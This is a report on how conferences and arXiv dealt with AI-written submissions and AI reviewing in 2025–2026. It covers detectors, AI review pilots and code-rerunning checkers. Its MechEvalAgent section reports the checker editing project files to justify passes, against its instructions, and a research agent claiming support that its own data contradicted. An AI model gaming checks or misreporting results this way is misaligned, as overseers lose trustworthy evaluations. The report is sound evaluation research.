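Pangram (version 3.3.2) flagged every window of text in 273 of the 969 submissions (28.2%). The chairs found this surprisingly high, so they scored papers from other venues. They chose FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, because its papers resemble many position papers. They also sampled the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations.

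| Papers | Number | Score of 50% or more | 90% or more | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS evaluations and datasets 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

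The 2022 papers predate ChatGPT, and none of them scored 50% or more, so Pangram does not simply mistake academic argument for machine prose. A sample of 159 can't rule out a small error rate, though. If Pangram wrongly gives high scores to a proportion p of such papers, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

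p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 159 papers, p is about 1.9%. At that rate, Pangram would have flagged about 18 of the 969 submissions even if people had written all of them unaided.

Larger tests suggest that the true false-positive rate is much lower. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran the same version of Pangram on 5,000 abstracts published in PNAS between 2009 and 2018. It labelled one AI-generated. The upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate is 0.11%, which would be about one paper in a pool the size of the NeurIPS track. An earlier audit, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), compared four detectors. According to Chicago Booth's *Digital inkpot*, Pangram was the only one that stayed within a strict limit on false positives across all the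 language models in the audit.

The NeurIPS rule allowed authors to polish their own prose with a model, but the FAccT and PNAS texts can't show how Pangram treats such prose. Some FAccT 2025 authors had probably used AI for copy-editing, yet only two of that year's 204 papers scored 50% or more, which hints that Pangram gives polished prose low scores. But nobody knows how many authors used AI this way. The papers had also already passed review, which may matter because accepted papers at the interpretability workshop had lower Pangram scores than rejected ones.

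The rise between 2025 and 2026 is easier to believe, because it appears in both NeurIPS tracks and another detector found AI-like writing increasing in earlier years. *MELD* (2026) ranked NeurIPS texts against those from 2022. The median text from 2021 was at about the 49th percentile, and the median from 2025 was at the 88th. The chairs thought something about position papers themselves also contributed to the high scores. They did not say what, but a model can write a position paper from a short prompt, without data or code.

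### Smaller windows

Because Pangram flags whole windows of text, a paper could score 100% even though its authors had written most of it. To address this objection, the chairs repeated the scan with windows of about 100 words instead of the usual 250 to 350. To see how much this reduced recall, they also generated ten "position papers" with ChatGPT and scored them using windows of three sizes.

| Window size | Submissions scoring 90% or more | ChatGPT papers scoring 70% or more | ChatGPT papers scoring 90% or more |
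|---|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 42.7% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| About 100 words | 12.7% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| About 50 words | Not reported | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The chairs chose the 100-word windows. With these windows, a 90% cut-off would have missed three of the ten papers that ChatGPT had written entirely. None of the ten scored 100%, although all ten did with the usual windows.

The fall from 42.7% to 12.7% does not mean that the other 30% of submissions were false alarms, but lost recall does not seem to explain the whole fall either. If ChatGPT had written every paper in the 42.7%, a recall of 70% would have left about 30% of submissions above the cut-off. The 70% is a rough estimate (95% confidence interval 35% to 93%), but even a recall of 35% would have left 15%. Many of these papers probably mixed human and machine prose within the longer windows, or came from models that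 Pangram recognises less easily than the one in the test.

### Twelve kinds of help, ten passages

To test what the rule permitted, the chairs then took a random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers and had GPT-5.5 work on it in twelve ways.

They considered proofreading and light copy-editing clearly permissible. They considered four uses borderline: heavy line editing, reorganising an argument, translation, and repeated rounds of revision by a person and a model. Another four clearly broke the rule: the model wrote a passage from a one-sentence plan, changed the substance of an argument, wrote a new passage, or wrote a new passage that a person then lightly edited. The last two tests were diagnostic. One inserted leftover chatbot phrases into human text, and the other had the model complete passages that a person had begun.

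Pangram flagged the clearly impermissible passages but none of those with permissible edits, even when the edits had changed the wording substantially. It never flagged a passage in which the model had written 20% or less. The chairs' written summary gives no separate result for borderline uses, which authors are most likely to dispute.

By the same formula as before, finding no flags in ten passages is compatible with a true flag rate of up to about 26%. Testing each passage in both a proofread and a lightly copy-edited version does not give twenty independent results, because a writer whose style resembles a model's may be flagged in both tests.

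That 26% applies to passages, and the share of papers wrongly rejected would be far lower if the errors were scattered at random. A paper of 6,000 words has about 60 windows of 100 words, and Pangram would have to flag 54 of them for a score of 90%, which would almost never happen by chance. But authors who polish one paragraph with a model tend to polish the others in the same way, so an error in one window could recur throughout the paper. The chairs could have checked this by having several models copy-edit all 159 FAccT papers and scoring the full edited papers. If none had scored highly, the upper limit of about 2% would have applied to copy-edited papers too.

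Detectors should be tested separately on translated text, since many researchers draft in another language. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the documentation for a later version, Pangram 4.1, excludes AI translations from the detector's scope. The documentation also excludes reference sections and warns of errors in text extracted from PDFs.

### What the detector misses

Nakajima and Mizuno also measured how often the same version of Pangram missed machine-written text. They had 23 language models reduce PNAS abstracts to lists of key points and then expand the lists into new abstracts. They counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labeled it fully human-written. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta.

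Muse-Glimmer came out after the NeurIPS deadline, so the higher figure has little bearing on these submissions, but it matters for anyone who wants to repeat the exercise. In the same study, detectors that the researchers trained on a developer's earlier models usually worked on its next one, but failed when the new model's vocabulary changed sharply. A venue would therefore have to retest its detector whenever a major model comes out. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September.

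Authors can also disguise AI-written text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram missed 13.5% of AI-rewritten abstracts of papers from 2023 to 2025, and 96.6% after a further step to make the text seem more human. An author who tries to deceive the chairs can therefore avoid rejection more easily than one who naively submits a model's first draft.

### 178 rejections and 123 requests for evidence

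The chairs combined the scores with what authors had declared and what else they had submitted.

| Pangram score | Further condition | Decision | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejection without appeal | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one of them above this threshold, or an author had another desk-rejected paper | Rejection without appeal | 79 |
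| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or made no declaration | Rejection without appeal | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Rejection unless the authors supplied evidence | 123 |

Of the submissions, 18.4% were rejected without appeal and 12.7% received requests for evidence. The submissions that received requests are not the same set as the 12.7% that scored at least 90%.

These thresholds must refer to the 100-word windows, because more than 400 papers scored 90% or more with Pangram's usual windows, and the chairs acted against only 301 papers in total. With the smaller windows, about 600 submissions scored at least 50%, so roughly 300 of them went on to reviewers. The chairs called their thresholds conservative, which is fair given these numbers.

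The rule for papers scoring 80% or more is harder to defend, because the same mistake can count twice. Suppose Pangram misjudges an author's style and scores two of their papers at 92% and 83%. The chairs would reject the first for its score, then treat that rejection as further evidence against the second. The second paper would be rejected without appeal, even if its co-authors had never seen the first.

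### Version history as proof

Authors of the 123 papers had until 15 June, less than two weeks, to show how they had written them. The chairs asked for a link to an online copy with its version history, and for three points in that history:

- a version from before the use of AI, which already contained the substance of the paper
- the version immediately after the most substantial AI edits
- the paper as submitted

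The authors also had to supply an analysis showing that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had properly checked the text afterwards, though the chairs were willing to consider equivalent evidence. If the five people who signed the announcement split the work equally, each could have had about 25 of these files to read.

This is much better evidence than a detector score, because it can show where the ideas came from and whether anyone revised the model's text. But using it to decide appeals also changes the standard. The call had limited AI to copy-editing and similar small changes, yet an author who had a model rephrase every sentence of a complete human draft might win the appeal.

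The call had included no instruction to keep such a record. Somebody who wrote offline and pasted the finished paper into a shared document might have nothing to show, however little AI they had used. A dishonest author could have an agent type a paper in stages, with plausible corrections, and the chairs describe no test of whether they could recognise a history faked this way. The chairs expect such records to become standard in future years. That would be fairer to honest authors, who could start keeping them early, but it would also give dishonest authors time to prepare.

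TMLR's interviews require no records. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives example questions: what problem does the paper address, what does this symbol stand for, and which part of the text supports this conclusion from the abstract? An author who worked offline can answer these as easily as anyone else, but the answers don't show who wrote the paper.

NeurIPS does not seem to have published how many of the 123 appeals succeeded, or how many authors withdrew instead. Those figures would be the best available evidence on the detector's errors, because they would compare high scores with documented authorship among the people the chairs were judging. If authors had proved compliance for 12 papers, about one in ten papers in that group would have been wrongly flagged. The true share could be higher, because some authors who complied would have had no records to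 prove it.

### Objections and the chairs' answers

The rule for papers scoring at least 50% is circular. The chairs disbelieved authors who denied using AI because of their Pangram scores, and then counted the denial as a reason for rejection. If two papers both score 60% and one author admits to using AI, that paper goes to reviewers. If the other author truthfully denies it, the chairs reject the paper and refuse an appeal, even if the author has an excellent version history to show them. The rule affected only 22 papers, and some of their authors may have broken an explicit requirement by declaring nothing. But it rules out an appeal in the cases where a false positive would be most unjust.

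Critics also object that the chairs had no set of 2026 position papers whose authorship they knew for certain. They had old papers, ten generated ones and ten short passages. A detector's average accuracy on such material does not establish who wrote a particular text, a problem that the linguist Emily Bender discusses in *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026). Before setting any threshold, the chairs could have asked a random sample of authors, with both low and high scores, for version histories.

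Some critics reported high Pangram scores for the chairs' own papers. Those scores would be evidence that the detector was wrong only if the chairs had written the papers without AI. They would not show that the chairs had broken any rule, since other venues let authors write with AI.

Pangram advises more caution than the chairs showed. Its *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection* compares the product to a metal detector, whose alarm justifies a further search but not an arrest. It suggests that teachers talk to the student and look at the revision history. The chairs did something similar for the 123 papers, but not for the 178.

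The chairs answered that the burden of closer investigation should not fall on the research community. Authors can limit their use of AI, which spares reviewers the problem, or keep records if they use it heavily. The chairs also thought relying on declarations was inadequate when so many submissions appeared to break the rule. ICML's hidden phrases could not be used instead, because organisers cannot plant anything in a paper before its authors write it.

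Even a perfect detector would leave open whether the chairs should reject a careful author's paper. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, divides authors into three types. Type A authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing. Type B authors let AI do much of both. Type C authors have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. A good detector flags B and C alike and almost never flags A, so the probability that a flagged paper comes from a type B author is approximately

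p_B / (p_B + p_C),

where p_B and p_C are the shares of the two types among all authors. Hullman would reject a flagged paper only if this probability exceeds

c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN),

where c_FP is the cost of rejecting an acceptable paper and c_FN the cost of letting an unacceptable one through.

Hullman supposes that 40% of authors are type B and 20% type C, and that a wrongful rejection is twice as bad as a wrongful pass. The probability and the threshold then both equal two-thirds, so the decision could go either way. If type C authors make up 25% instead, the probability falls to 62%, and the flag alone no longer justifies rejection. The same happens if a wrongful rejection is three times as bad, because the threshold rises to 75%. Hullman admits that the shares are guesses.

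At the starting shares, about 59 of the 178 rejected papers would have come from authors with ideas of their own. Those authors would still have broken the track's rule, which was about the writing. Hullman's model therefore challenges the rule more than the detector. The chairs had anticipated this challenge by arguing that reviewers cannot tell the two types of author apart. One reader of Hullman's post would reject papers from both types.

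Hullman also worries that authors will work on avoiding the phrases that detectors flag, which does not improve the research. But Hullman doubts that discouraging people from writing with AI currently harms science as much as having to review so many questionable papers does.

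## AI reviewers used on purpose: ICLR 2025, AAAI-26 and checks that run the code

ICML and NeurIPS tried to keep language models out of work they wanted people to do, but two other conferences openly used models in reviewing. At ICLR 2025, a model advised reviewers on how to improve their reviews. At AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a model wrote a complete review of every paper that reached full review. A separate project in alignment research gave a model the code behind interpretability studies and had it rerun the experiments.

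### Private advice for reviewers at ICLR 2025

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that read each review alongside the paper and looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The agent did not judge the paper or add its own criticisms.

Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which the agent would comment on none, half or all of a paper's reviews. In total, 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews were selected for feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 independently drafted comments. Other copies merged the drafts, removed wrong or petty comments and formatted the rest. Automated tests then blocked any feedback that merely praised or repeated the review. Only the reviewer and the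 program chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it. Each review cost about 50 cents to process.

The agent had no suggestions for 2,692 of the selected reviews, and its comments on another 829 failed the tests. Reviewers received feedback on the other 18,946, usually three or four comments per review. One reviewer had asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The agent pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. Another had complained that the authors had tested their method only on classification. The agent suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer copied them word for word into the review. Some of the LLM text that Sharma and colleagues found in ICLR 2025 reviews may therefore have come from the conference's own tool.

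Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the agent's effect, because the 26.6% excludes selected reviewers whose reviews needed no feedback. Even if none of those reviewers made changes, the rate among everyone selected would be 22.4%, still 13 percentage points above the control group.

The evidence that the revisions improved the reviews is weaker. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had chosen these pairs from reviewers who received three or four comments and adopted more than 60% of them. The 89% therefore applies to the minority of reviewers who took most of the advice. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, which may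 have swayed the judges, as padding did in the earlier NeurIPS experiment.

In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, ICLR's summary of the results, Zou and Thakkar report that the feedback improved quality "in 89% of the cases" but don't say how the pairs were chosen. By Claude's count, the share of revising reviewers who adopted at least one suggestion was coincidentally also 89%.

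Random selection gives better evidence about what happened next.

| | Selected for feedback | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in review length | 21 words | 7 words |
| Average length of author rebuttal | 855 words | 807 words |
| Average length of reviewer's reply | 116 words | 110 words |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

In the last row, the papers counted as selected had at least one review selected for feedback. The agent made discussions slightly longer but had no significant effect on average scores or acceptance. Given the group sizes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in acceptance rates runs from about −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect on acceptance but not a small increase.

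Reviewers had mixed opinions of the feedback. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of them and interviewed nine for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the feedback 4.51 for relevance but 3.88 for constructiveness, the latter statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Experienced reviewers were less likely to revise their reviews. One reviewer found the suggestions "somewhat redundant", and another blamed laziness for not acting on them. Of these volunteers, 57% said they had revised their reviews, more than twice the share in the experiment, so they were not typical.

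Neither study tested whether the reviewers' criticisms were correct. The agent rarely pointed out reviewers' misunderstandings, because it had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it. It may have helped a reviewer who had misread a proof state a mistaken objection more precisely.

### One labelled AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

AAAI-26 received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 reviewers and chairs. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one review written by OpenAI's GPT-5 and clearly labelled as AI-generated. These reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviews.

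AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) promised that people would make all the decisions and that authors could answer the AI review like any other. However, AAAI rejects some papers in a first phase, before authors can reply. The senior committee members who made those decisions could read the AI review, so an uncorrected mistake in it might count against a paper.

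Biswas and colleagues had found that simply asking a model for a review gave poor results, and that GPT-5 misread equations and tables in PDFs. They therefore converted each paper into structured text and gave the model both versions. The model then examined the paper in five stages, with the findings of earlier stages available to later ones:

1. Story: whether the paper identifies a real gap in earlier work and has evidence for its main claim.
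2. Presentation: whether a researcher could follow it.
3. Evaluations: whether the comparisons, data and statistics are adequate.
4. Correctness: whether the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables are right.
5. Significance: how the paper compares with related work.

The model could run Python code to check evaluations and correctness, and search the web to assess significance. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. Another model looked for reviews that were offensive, biased or incomplete, or that revealed an author's identity, and the researchers read the ones it flagged. The whole job took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper, or under $23,000 in total. OpenAI donated credits to cover this.

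The model had to assess significance without considering preprints or other work that had not been peer reviewed. This instruction would suit alignment research badly, because the model might rate an idea as new when researchers had been discussing it on the Alignment Forum for years.

### What the participants thought

Authors, reviewers and chairs returned 5,834 survey responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human reviews. They rated AI reviews better than human ones on six of nine measures. The table gives the five largest advantages and all three disadvantages of AI reviews, on a scale from −2 to 2.

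| Measure | Advantage of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors in the review itself | −0.22 |
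| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. While 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper, 55.6% said it had not. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews were poor at judging novelty and importance.

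People chose whether to answer the survey, and authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors are harsher about reviews of their own papers than committee members are about their colleagues' reviews, the overall comparison is biased towards the AI reviews. The differences between ratings of AI and human reviews were larger among authors than among committee members.

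Respondents can also report only whether a criticism seemed right. The survey would not reveal an error that the AI and everyone else missed.

Every paper received an AI review, so AAAI had no control group for testing whether the reviews changed or improved decisions. AAAI could have created one by withholding the AI review from a random tenth of the papers, as ICLR did through random selection. For the 2027 conference, AAAI planned to revise the system and show reviewers the AI review only after they had submitted their own, which makes it harder to copy and keeps it from influencing their first opinion.

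### A test with planted errors

To measure accuracy directly, Biswas and colleagues had GPT-5.4 insert 783 errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. Each altered version contained one error of a type that matched one of the five stages. The AAAI system reviewed every version, and another model judged whether the review had identified the error. For comparison, the researchers also generated reviews with a single prompt.

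| Type of error | Planted | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

Dividing the work into stages clearly helped, but the system lost some findings when it combined the results into one review. The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of the errors of that type, while the final reviews caught 45%.

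The 64% is hard to interpret because many of the planted errors were trivial, and leaving those out of a review may have been right. Two people checked a sample of 35 errors. They agreed that 22 were mistakes a reviewer should report and nine were too minor to mention, and they disagreed about the other four. The model's judgements of which errors the reviews had caught were more reliable. Two other people checked 40 of these judgements and agreed that 39 were correct.

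Biswas and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate. A system that complained about everything would catch most planted errors, and the survey's respondents said that AI reviews focused too much on minor issues and made more technical errors than human reviews. Zubeldia and colleagues found low false positive rates, but their tests used different prompts and errors. No human reviewers examined the altered papers, so the test can't confirm the respondents' belief that the AI was better at finding technical errors.

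The references in the AI reviews were much more reliable than the bibliographies older models produced from memory. GPTZero's checker flagged ten of the 1,356 references in a sample of 100 reviews. The researchers looked up those ten and found only one mistake, a real paper attributed to the wrong conference.

The researchers disclosed the model but withheld the exact prompts, so that authors could not tailor their papers to them. Baumann and colleagues want venues to publish prompts so that outsiders can test how easily authors can manipulate the system. A venue could address both concerns by giving the prompts to independent testers in confidence.

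### Running the code behind interpretability papers

The AAAI system had access only to the PDF of each paper. It could test an equation in Python, but it could not check whether the experiments produced the reported numbers. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tried to make this check possible for mechanistic interpretability research. Their system, MechEvalAgent, uses Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to inspect a study's code and data and rerun its experiments.

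They chose interpretability partly because its claims are often concrete enough to test. For example, if researchers claim that a particular circuit (a small set of a model's components) performs a task, someone with the code can run the circuit without the rest of the model.

Bai and colleagues evaluated 30 projects using MechEvalAgent, which applied a checklist of pass-or-fail questions in three areas. People wrote ten of the projects, and an AI research agent produced the other 20. Half of the agent's projects repeated known results, and half explored open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

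The coherence checks compare the plan, the code, the results and the conclusions. A study fails if the authors planned one experiment and ran another, or if they drew a conclusion that their results contradict. Other checks test whether the effects are large enough to matter and whether the authors reported their uncertainty.

To test reproducibility, MechEvalAgent first checks whether the code runs and performs the calculations described. A new session of the model then repeats the experiment from the plan and the code, without access to the original report, so that it can't copy the published conclusions. Another agent compares the two sets of results, which must agree to within 5%.

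The generalisability checks test whether the finding also holds in another model or on new data, and whether a new method works on a similar task. The agent may try up to three times to find a suitable case, and one successful example is enough. This standard is lenient, because a finding could pass by holding in one other model even if it fails in most others.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These figures overstate how serious the problems were. A crashed block of code could count as a failure even if the research agent had fixed the problem in the next block, and the most common coherence failure was not reporting statistical uncertainty.

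### How well it agreed with people

Three of the researchers applied the same checklist by hand, with one person per project. They averaged 2.2 hours per project, while MechEvalAgent usually took under half an hour for the AI-generated projects and about an hour for the human ones. Its verdicts matched theirs more than 80% of the time.

Much of that agreement would occur by chance, because projects passed most of the checks. If two judges each randomly passed 76% of the checks, roughly MechEvalAgent's own pass rate, they would agree 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 0.64). The actual agreement is still well above chance, but it depended on running the code. When the agent could only read the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average, and the agent failed too many projects.

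The human judges identified 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the judges had missed. But it had an advantage, because the researchers ran it three times and counted a failure if any run found it, while each human judge evaluated a project once. Some of the extra failures may also be unimportant. MechEvalAgent and the judges disagreed most often about redundant code. MechEvalAgent marked it as a fault when the research agent had copied a block instead of writing a reusable function, but the judges generally did not object. The figure of 51 is also uncertain, because the per-project averages in the paper's appendix add up to about 137 extra problems.

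### A correlation based on 20 examples

Rerunning an experiment exposed one of the problems that the human judges missed. The AI research agent had studied how a model completes acronyms, such as CEO after "Chief Executive Officer". It identified a circuit and reported a correlation of 0.66 between output scores as evidence that the circuit was responsible.

MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions, ran the test on the whole dataset and got a correlation of 0.72. This differs from the original value by about 9%, which is over the 5% limit, and the difference appeared in all three evaluation runs. It arose because the original code calculated the correlation from only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention.

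The new figure was better than the original, so the rerun did not refute the claim about the circuit. The two figures may also be consistent, because if each example contributed one pair of values, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.66 from 20 examples would be about 0.31 to 0.85. The undisclosed subset matters because readers would think the estimate was much more precise than it was. A reviewer who read only the report could not have discovered the subset, and the human judge who had the code overlooked it.

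Other problems did undermine the conclusions. In a replication of a well-known study of how GPT-2 works out who receives something in a sentence, the research agent wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis. But the proposed circuit retained −4.2% of the model's normal performance, so on its own it favoured the wrong answer. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion and repeated it despite its own data.

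People still found 20 problems that MechEvalAgent missed. In a study of multilingual instructions, for example, a judge noticed that the agent had presented a figure from one translation task as if it applied to all the tasks.

### What a rerun can and cannot establish

A successful rerun shows that the code works and produces the reported numbers from the data. Inspecting the files can also reveal that code for some experiments is missing. MechEvalAgent found that a public repository for a human-written study on erasing concepts from models lacked the code for its adversarial tests. Those tests matter for safety because they show whether an attacker can recover knowledge that developers tried to remove. Outsiders can't use the repository to check the published results, though the missing code doesn't show that those results are wrong.

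The checker also needs supervision. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and the researchers had to restrict its access. It tended to avoid negative verdicts when a rule was ambiguous. A venue using such a system would need to keep an untouched copy of the code and a full record of what the agent ran.

Rerunning an analysis may not expose fraud, because correct code will reproduce the published numbers from an invented data file. Requiring working code would still make it harder to write invented papers like those in *BadScientist*, since the author would have to fake the files as well as the text.

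A rerun also can't show that an experiment measures the safety property it names. Suppose researchers train a simple classifier on a model's internal activity as it processes true and false statements. The classifier tells the two apart 95% of the time, and the researchers claim to have found a signal inside the model that reveals deception. MechEvalAgent might reproduce the 95%, get a similar result in another model and pass the study on every check. But the classifier may detect only falsehood, and a model can say something false by mistake or deceive with statements that are all true. Somebody would have to design a different experiment to tell deception from error, such as one that compares deliberate lies with honest mistakes.

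Interpretability researchers also disagree about what counts as a correct explanation of a model's behaviour. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues call the notion "often ad-hoc" in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* and propose formal axioms for it. Without an agreed standard, two studies can both be reproducible and still contradict each other. A later study of the two conflicting papers cited in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* found that each was partly right, but that inconsistent methods made their results impossible to compare. Rerunning each paper's code might have confirmed both sets of numbers without explaining why the conclusions differed.

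## Preprints and forum posts: arXiv, LessWrong and the EA Forum

Much alignment research first appears, without review, on arXiv, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum. In 2025 and 2026 these sites wrote rules about language models. arXiv penalizes authors who leave evidence that they did not check a model's output, and it limits how many papers a person can submit. The forums mainly try to let readers know whether a person or a model wrote the text. None of the sites tries to verify the claims in what it publishes.

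### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv lets authors write with language models if they report any significant use, and holds every author responsible for the whole paper. In May 2026 it added a penalty. Thomas Dietterich, the chair of its computer science section, announced on X that arXiv would ban authors for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a model's output. As 404 Media reported, Dietterich's examples were fabricated references and leftover remarks from the model to the author. One such remark tells the author to fill in a table with "the real numbers from your experiments".

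A high Pangram score would presumably not be enough, so authors who let a model write every word but check them all have little to fear. A leftover chatbot remark is stronger evidence than a nonexistent reference, because anyone who had read the paper would have removed the remark, but an author can copy a nonexistent reference from Google Scholar in good faith. A single bad reference doesn't justify Dietterich's conclusion that "we can't trust anything in the paper".

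According to AI Directory, Dietterich told 404 Media that a moderator and a section chair must both confirm the problem before arXiv imposes a ban, and that authors can appeal. Tay, a data services librarian in Singapore, notes that the announcement came in a thread on X rather than on a formal page of arXiv's site. Some authors may therefore not learn of the penalty until they receive it.

Dietterich also said that after the year-long ban, arXiv would accept an author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue had accepted them, which removes most of the point of a preprint. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder practice to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only in some cases, depending on the offence. It typically lifts the restriction after three peer-reviewed papers.

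arXiv looks for suspect papers with a detection algorithm, and readers can file complaints about those it misses. It usually holds all the co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands it makes an exception, and lets the collaboration identify and discipline whoever posted the paper without clearance. A five-person team gets no such exception.

In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin, who campaigns for research integrity, welcomed the ban as a measure against paper mills. These businesses produce papers and sell places on the author list. She said academic publishing had many rules but few ways to enforce them.

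Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubted that arXiv could enforce this rule. Based on estimates by Zhao and colleagues, Richardson expected thousands of manuscripts with fabricated references to appear on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. If there were 5,000 cases a year and each took an hour in total, the work would occupy nearly three people full-time. If arXiv pursued only 250 of them, a careless author would face a 5% chance of a ban, and Richardson warned that a low risk gives authors little reason to change.

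arXiv did ban a group of authors over fabricated references in May, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), which summarises a *Nature* report. It does not seem to have published how many authors it has banned since, or how many appeals have succeeded, so outsiders can't calculate the real risk. The ban may also teach authors to remove the evidence. Someone who searches the manuscript for chatbot phrases and confirms that each reference exists is fairly safe, even if nobody has looked at the results.

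### Two submissions a month

arXiv had already tightened its rules for computer science. In autumn 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers there unless they had passed peer review. The following January it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, as Gault (2026) recounts.

The restriction on position papers matters for alignment, where researchers often argue for a view without reporting an experiment. arXiv gave no figures to support the restriction. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, ran two detectors on computer science papers and found that machine-written text was more common in review papers than in others. But review papers are a small part of the total, and the estimated number of LLM-generated papers was almost six times higher among the rest, so restricting review papers left most of the machine-written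 papers untouched. The rule could also halve the number of papers in Computers and Society, which includes work on AI policy.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter, in every subject, to two new papers per calendar month. The announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Previously, few people could write papers fast enough to need a limit, and moderators dealt with those people individually. Monthly submissions then nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions in the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold (闻乐, 2026).

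Dietterich said a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks. Rejected submissions also count against the allowance, because moderators spend time on a bad paper whether or not they accept it.

Unlike the ban, the cap requires no judgement about anyone's conduct, so it is easy to enforce. But it barely restricts someone who steadily produces careless work. A solo author can still send arXiv 24 papers a year, compared with two under TMLR's quota. The cap also delays good papers, as Sigurðsson conceded. Later in October nearly 4,000 papers were waiting to appear, about four days' work for arXiv's volunteers.

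Teams can avoid the cap by taking turns submitting, because it applies only to the person who submits the paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this. Three people who write everything together can post six papers a month. TMLR closed this loophole by counting each paper toward every co-author's limit.

Avasthi (2026) objects to any such limit, arguing that arXiv has capped the monthly output of science at what its volunteers have time for, when researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. This is a good argument for expanding moderation, but arXiv still has to decide what to do with the papers it can't process this month. arXiv is testing language models as moderators, though Dietterich said they were still far from deployment.

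### The record in October

According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received a monthly record of 42,152 submissions in October, 1,789 more than in September. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the author cap, so the increase does not show that the cap failed.

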